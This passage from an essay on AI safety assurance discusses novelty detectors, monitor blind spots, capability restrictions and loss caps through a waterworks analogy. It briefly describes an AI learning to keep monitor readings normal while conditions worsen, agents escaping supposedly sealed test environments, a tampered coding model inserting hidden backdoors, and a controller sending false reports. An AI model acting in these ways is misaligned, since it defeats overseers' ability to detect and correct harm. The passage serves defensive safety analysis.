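Most tests of these detectors use images. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random novel image a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another measure is the share of one group, usually the novel images, that the detector gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other group right.

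Detectors have become much better at recognizing images that differ clearly from the training set. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results on four collections of such images, where the average error was about 70% for a simple baseline and 20% for a more recent method. The paper's own method, described there as state of the art, also uses text describing things outside the familiar classes. But it reduced the error by only about 2% compared with earlier methods on a harder benchmark, where the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports errors mostly between 52% and 60% for several detectors on NINCO, a similarly hard collection, although their AUROC was a respectable 0.80 to 0.85.

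A detector that gets 95% of familiar inputs right would still raise too many false alarms at a waterworks. With one reading a minute, the other 5% would cause 72 false alarms a day. The operators would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then miss even more of the novel inputs.

Making a model more accurate does not necessarily make its monitor better. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently. No detector was best for all of them. On average, detection improved with the classifier's accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly above that. Engineers who retrain a model should therefore retest its monitor.

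Test results can also be wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector that scored 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The supposedly novel documents were memos, but the data that defined what was normal also contained memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from that data and retrained the models, the score rose to 0.911. The opposite mistake, testing on novel examples so unusual that any detector would find them, would be worse for a safety case.

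An acidity sensor could still easily detect the strong acid from 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate. The poor results matter more for AI systems that take in images or text, where it is much harder to say in advance which features would reveal a problem.

### Differences that the monitor's features leave out

A monitor can respond only to the features it measures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tried to detect dogs from its internal features, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network could distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped heavily.

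If an event doesn't change the distribution of the measured features, the monitor will detect it only as often as it raises false alarms. More generally, the monitor's detection rate for an event is at most its false-alarm rate plus the total variation distance between the feature distributions on normal days and on days with the event. Suppose the tank test raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal days, and a neutral poison shifts the distribution of readings by a total variation distance of 0.02. The test will then detect the poison on at most 2.1% of the days when it is present.

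Adding sensors helps, but each one brings its own false alarms. If 100 independent sensors each raise a false alarm on 0.1% of days, at least one will do so on about 10% of days. Watching only the features that matter would be better, but which features matter depends on the event. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions among a network's features, detection of novel images improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, and finding them required examples of those images.

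Sometimes the features contain the relevant information, but nobody knows how to look for it yet. In one of Balachandran's tests, the novel class was online messages about Mac hardware. Detectors trained only on familiar messages all scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a simple classifier also trained on labelled novel messages reached 0.882. This is one class in a single researcher's preprint, but it agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. In a safety setting, labelled examples of a surprise usually become available only after it has happened.

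Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch, because the detector still measures whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source. Their argument is strongest for new inputs that resemble familiar data. With better features, detectors do catch many clearly different inputs, as the improvement on image collections shows.

A monitor that reuses the world model's own features will tend to miss whatever the model misses. Wang and colleagues warn of such joint failures in systems that use a shared representation for prediction and evaluation. A separate instrument is safer. The waterworks could keep fish in a tank of treated water with the chlorine removed, and close the valve if the fish fell ill. The fish would react to many poisons that no engineer had listed, although not to one that harms only people. In 2026, agents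 being tested in supposedly sealed environments reached outside systems. A developer running such tests could watch for outgoing connections at the edge of the network instead of relying on the agents' own logs.

Monitoring is harder when the AI can influence the monitor's readings than when departures are accidental. If the AI does better when no alarm sounds, it may learn to keep the readings normal while conditions get worse. Tests on accidental departures would then greatly overstate d.

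### Restricting what the system can do

A restriction reduces u itself. Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a system stay where physical theories are known to be accurate is one such restriction. For example, if engineers have checked the equations for mixing chlorine only at flows between 50 and 200 litres per second, the specification can require the flow to stay in that range. The verifier then has to prove that no command from the controller will take the flow outside it.

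This proof covers only departures that the controller causes through variables in the model. It does not cover the actions of a tanker driver, who can take the works outside the model's domain without changing the flow. It therefore helps to separate departures that the AI causes from all others. Suppose the controller also orders chemicals, and the one in 10,000 chance of a departure per year is made up of 7 in 100,000 from its own choices and 3 in 100,000 from other causes. Removing its power to order chemicals can then lower u to 3 in 100,000 at best.

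Restrictions also make the system less useful. The table gives some hypothetical examples.

| Restriction at the waterworks | What it costs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The dose can change by at most 10% per hour | A slow response when the river suddenly becomes dirty | The wrong chemical in the tank |
| The controller can order only from three approved suppliers | Higher prices and occasional shortages | A mistake by an approved driver |
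| The controller has no connection to the internet | No remote repairs or weather forecasts | An infected memory stick that an engineer brings in |
| The works closes during floods | No water from the works when the town may need it | Contamination in dry weather |

The first restriction applies no matter why the dose changes, so, like the acidity valve, it also works against causes nobody has listed.

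An extreme version is an AI that only proves theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that can interact only with a formal proof checker and add facts to a library. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, and would never take an action that meaningfully influences the outside world. This would rule out most routes to harm, including many that nobody has described. Harm could still come from, for example, people using its results in dangerous ways or faults in the hardware that runs it. The restrictions would also make the system far less useful, since it could not run a waterworks or answer an email.

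Restrictions can also apply to time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify because the verifier has less of the future to consider. But if u is one in 10,000 per year and nothing changes between approvals, twelve one-month approvals carry the same total risk as one approval for the year. Renewal reduces the risk only if someone uses it to look for changes, such as a new haulier.

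The conflict between safety and usefulness is much worse for a general AI system. People want such a system partly because it can handle situations its developers did not foresee, which is where a world model is most likely to be inadequate. The pessimistic agent makes a similar trade-off, avoiding unfamiliar actions but relying on a mentor for anything new. Even a tightly restricted system can do harm through a permitted action whose effects the model leaves out. For instance, a controller that may only send reports could send a false one that an engineer acts on.

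### Capping the loss

Insurers often have to cover events with no useful record. In a 2026 analysis, the reinsurer Gen Re shows how they can limit their losses without estimating a probability. Its example is a hypothetical insurer that collects $150 million a year in premiums on 10,000 cyber policies, each paying out up to $2 million. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer can expect to pay $50 million.

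Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in. The insurer has no record of such an event, so it cannot estimate the probability. But it can calculate the most it would have to pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. If the policies limit payments for this kind of shared failure to $100,000 each, the maximum falls to $400 million.

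If a loss can never exceed L, its expected value cannot exceed L either, whatever the probabilities are. An insurer that can afford to lose L does not need to know how likely the loss is.

To find the largest shared failure, the insurer needs a map of which customers depend on which suppliers. A supplier missing from the map, like an unrepresented event, could affect more than 4,000 customers, so in Gen Re's words, "the bound is as complete as the map". Even without a map, a single shared failure could cost the insurer at most 10,000 × $100,000, or $1 billion. This larger limit depends only on the policies, so it holds even for suppliers nobody has thought of, as long as the policy wording covers the event.

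The cap limits what the insurer pays but does not reduce the damage. If all 4,000 customers lost at least $2 million each, lowering the limit would shift $7.6 billion in losses from the insurer to them. Limiting a company's legal liability for its AI would likewise leave others to bear the losses above the limit.

A waterworks needs a cap on the harm itself. Suppose the town has 20,000 people, and the engineers divide the supply into ten separate zones of 2,000. If contamination can enter only one zone before someone notices it, at most 2,000 people will drink the contaminated water, whatever the contaminant is. The engineers can set this cap without listing possible poisons or estimating probabilities. But if all ten zones draw from the same contact tank, a wrong delivery to that tank can reach everyone, just as one coding assistant can affect thousands of customers. The cap would also fail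 for a contaminant that takes years to cause symptoms, because nobody would notice it while it was still in one zone.

I know of no comparable cap for general AI systems. The closest proposals Dalrymple and colleagues mention are chips that work only in certain places, stop after a fixed time, or can be slowed down or switched off remotely. These limit how much the system can compute, and where and when, but not how much damage it can do with the computation it is allowed. The zones at the waterworks cap the harm because each litre of water can reach only so many people. Dangerous software or a recipe for a weapon may take very little computation to produce, and people can then copy it without limit.

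Narrower caps are possible. A company could give a purchasing agent an account that holds $1,000 and cannot be overdrawn. The agent could then spend at most $1,000, even if it made a mistake, was tricked or met a situation nobody had considered. But it could still use that money to order the wrong chemical for the waterworks.
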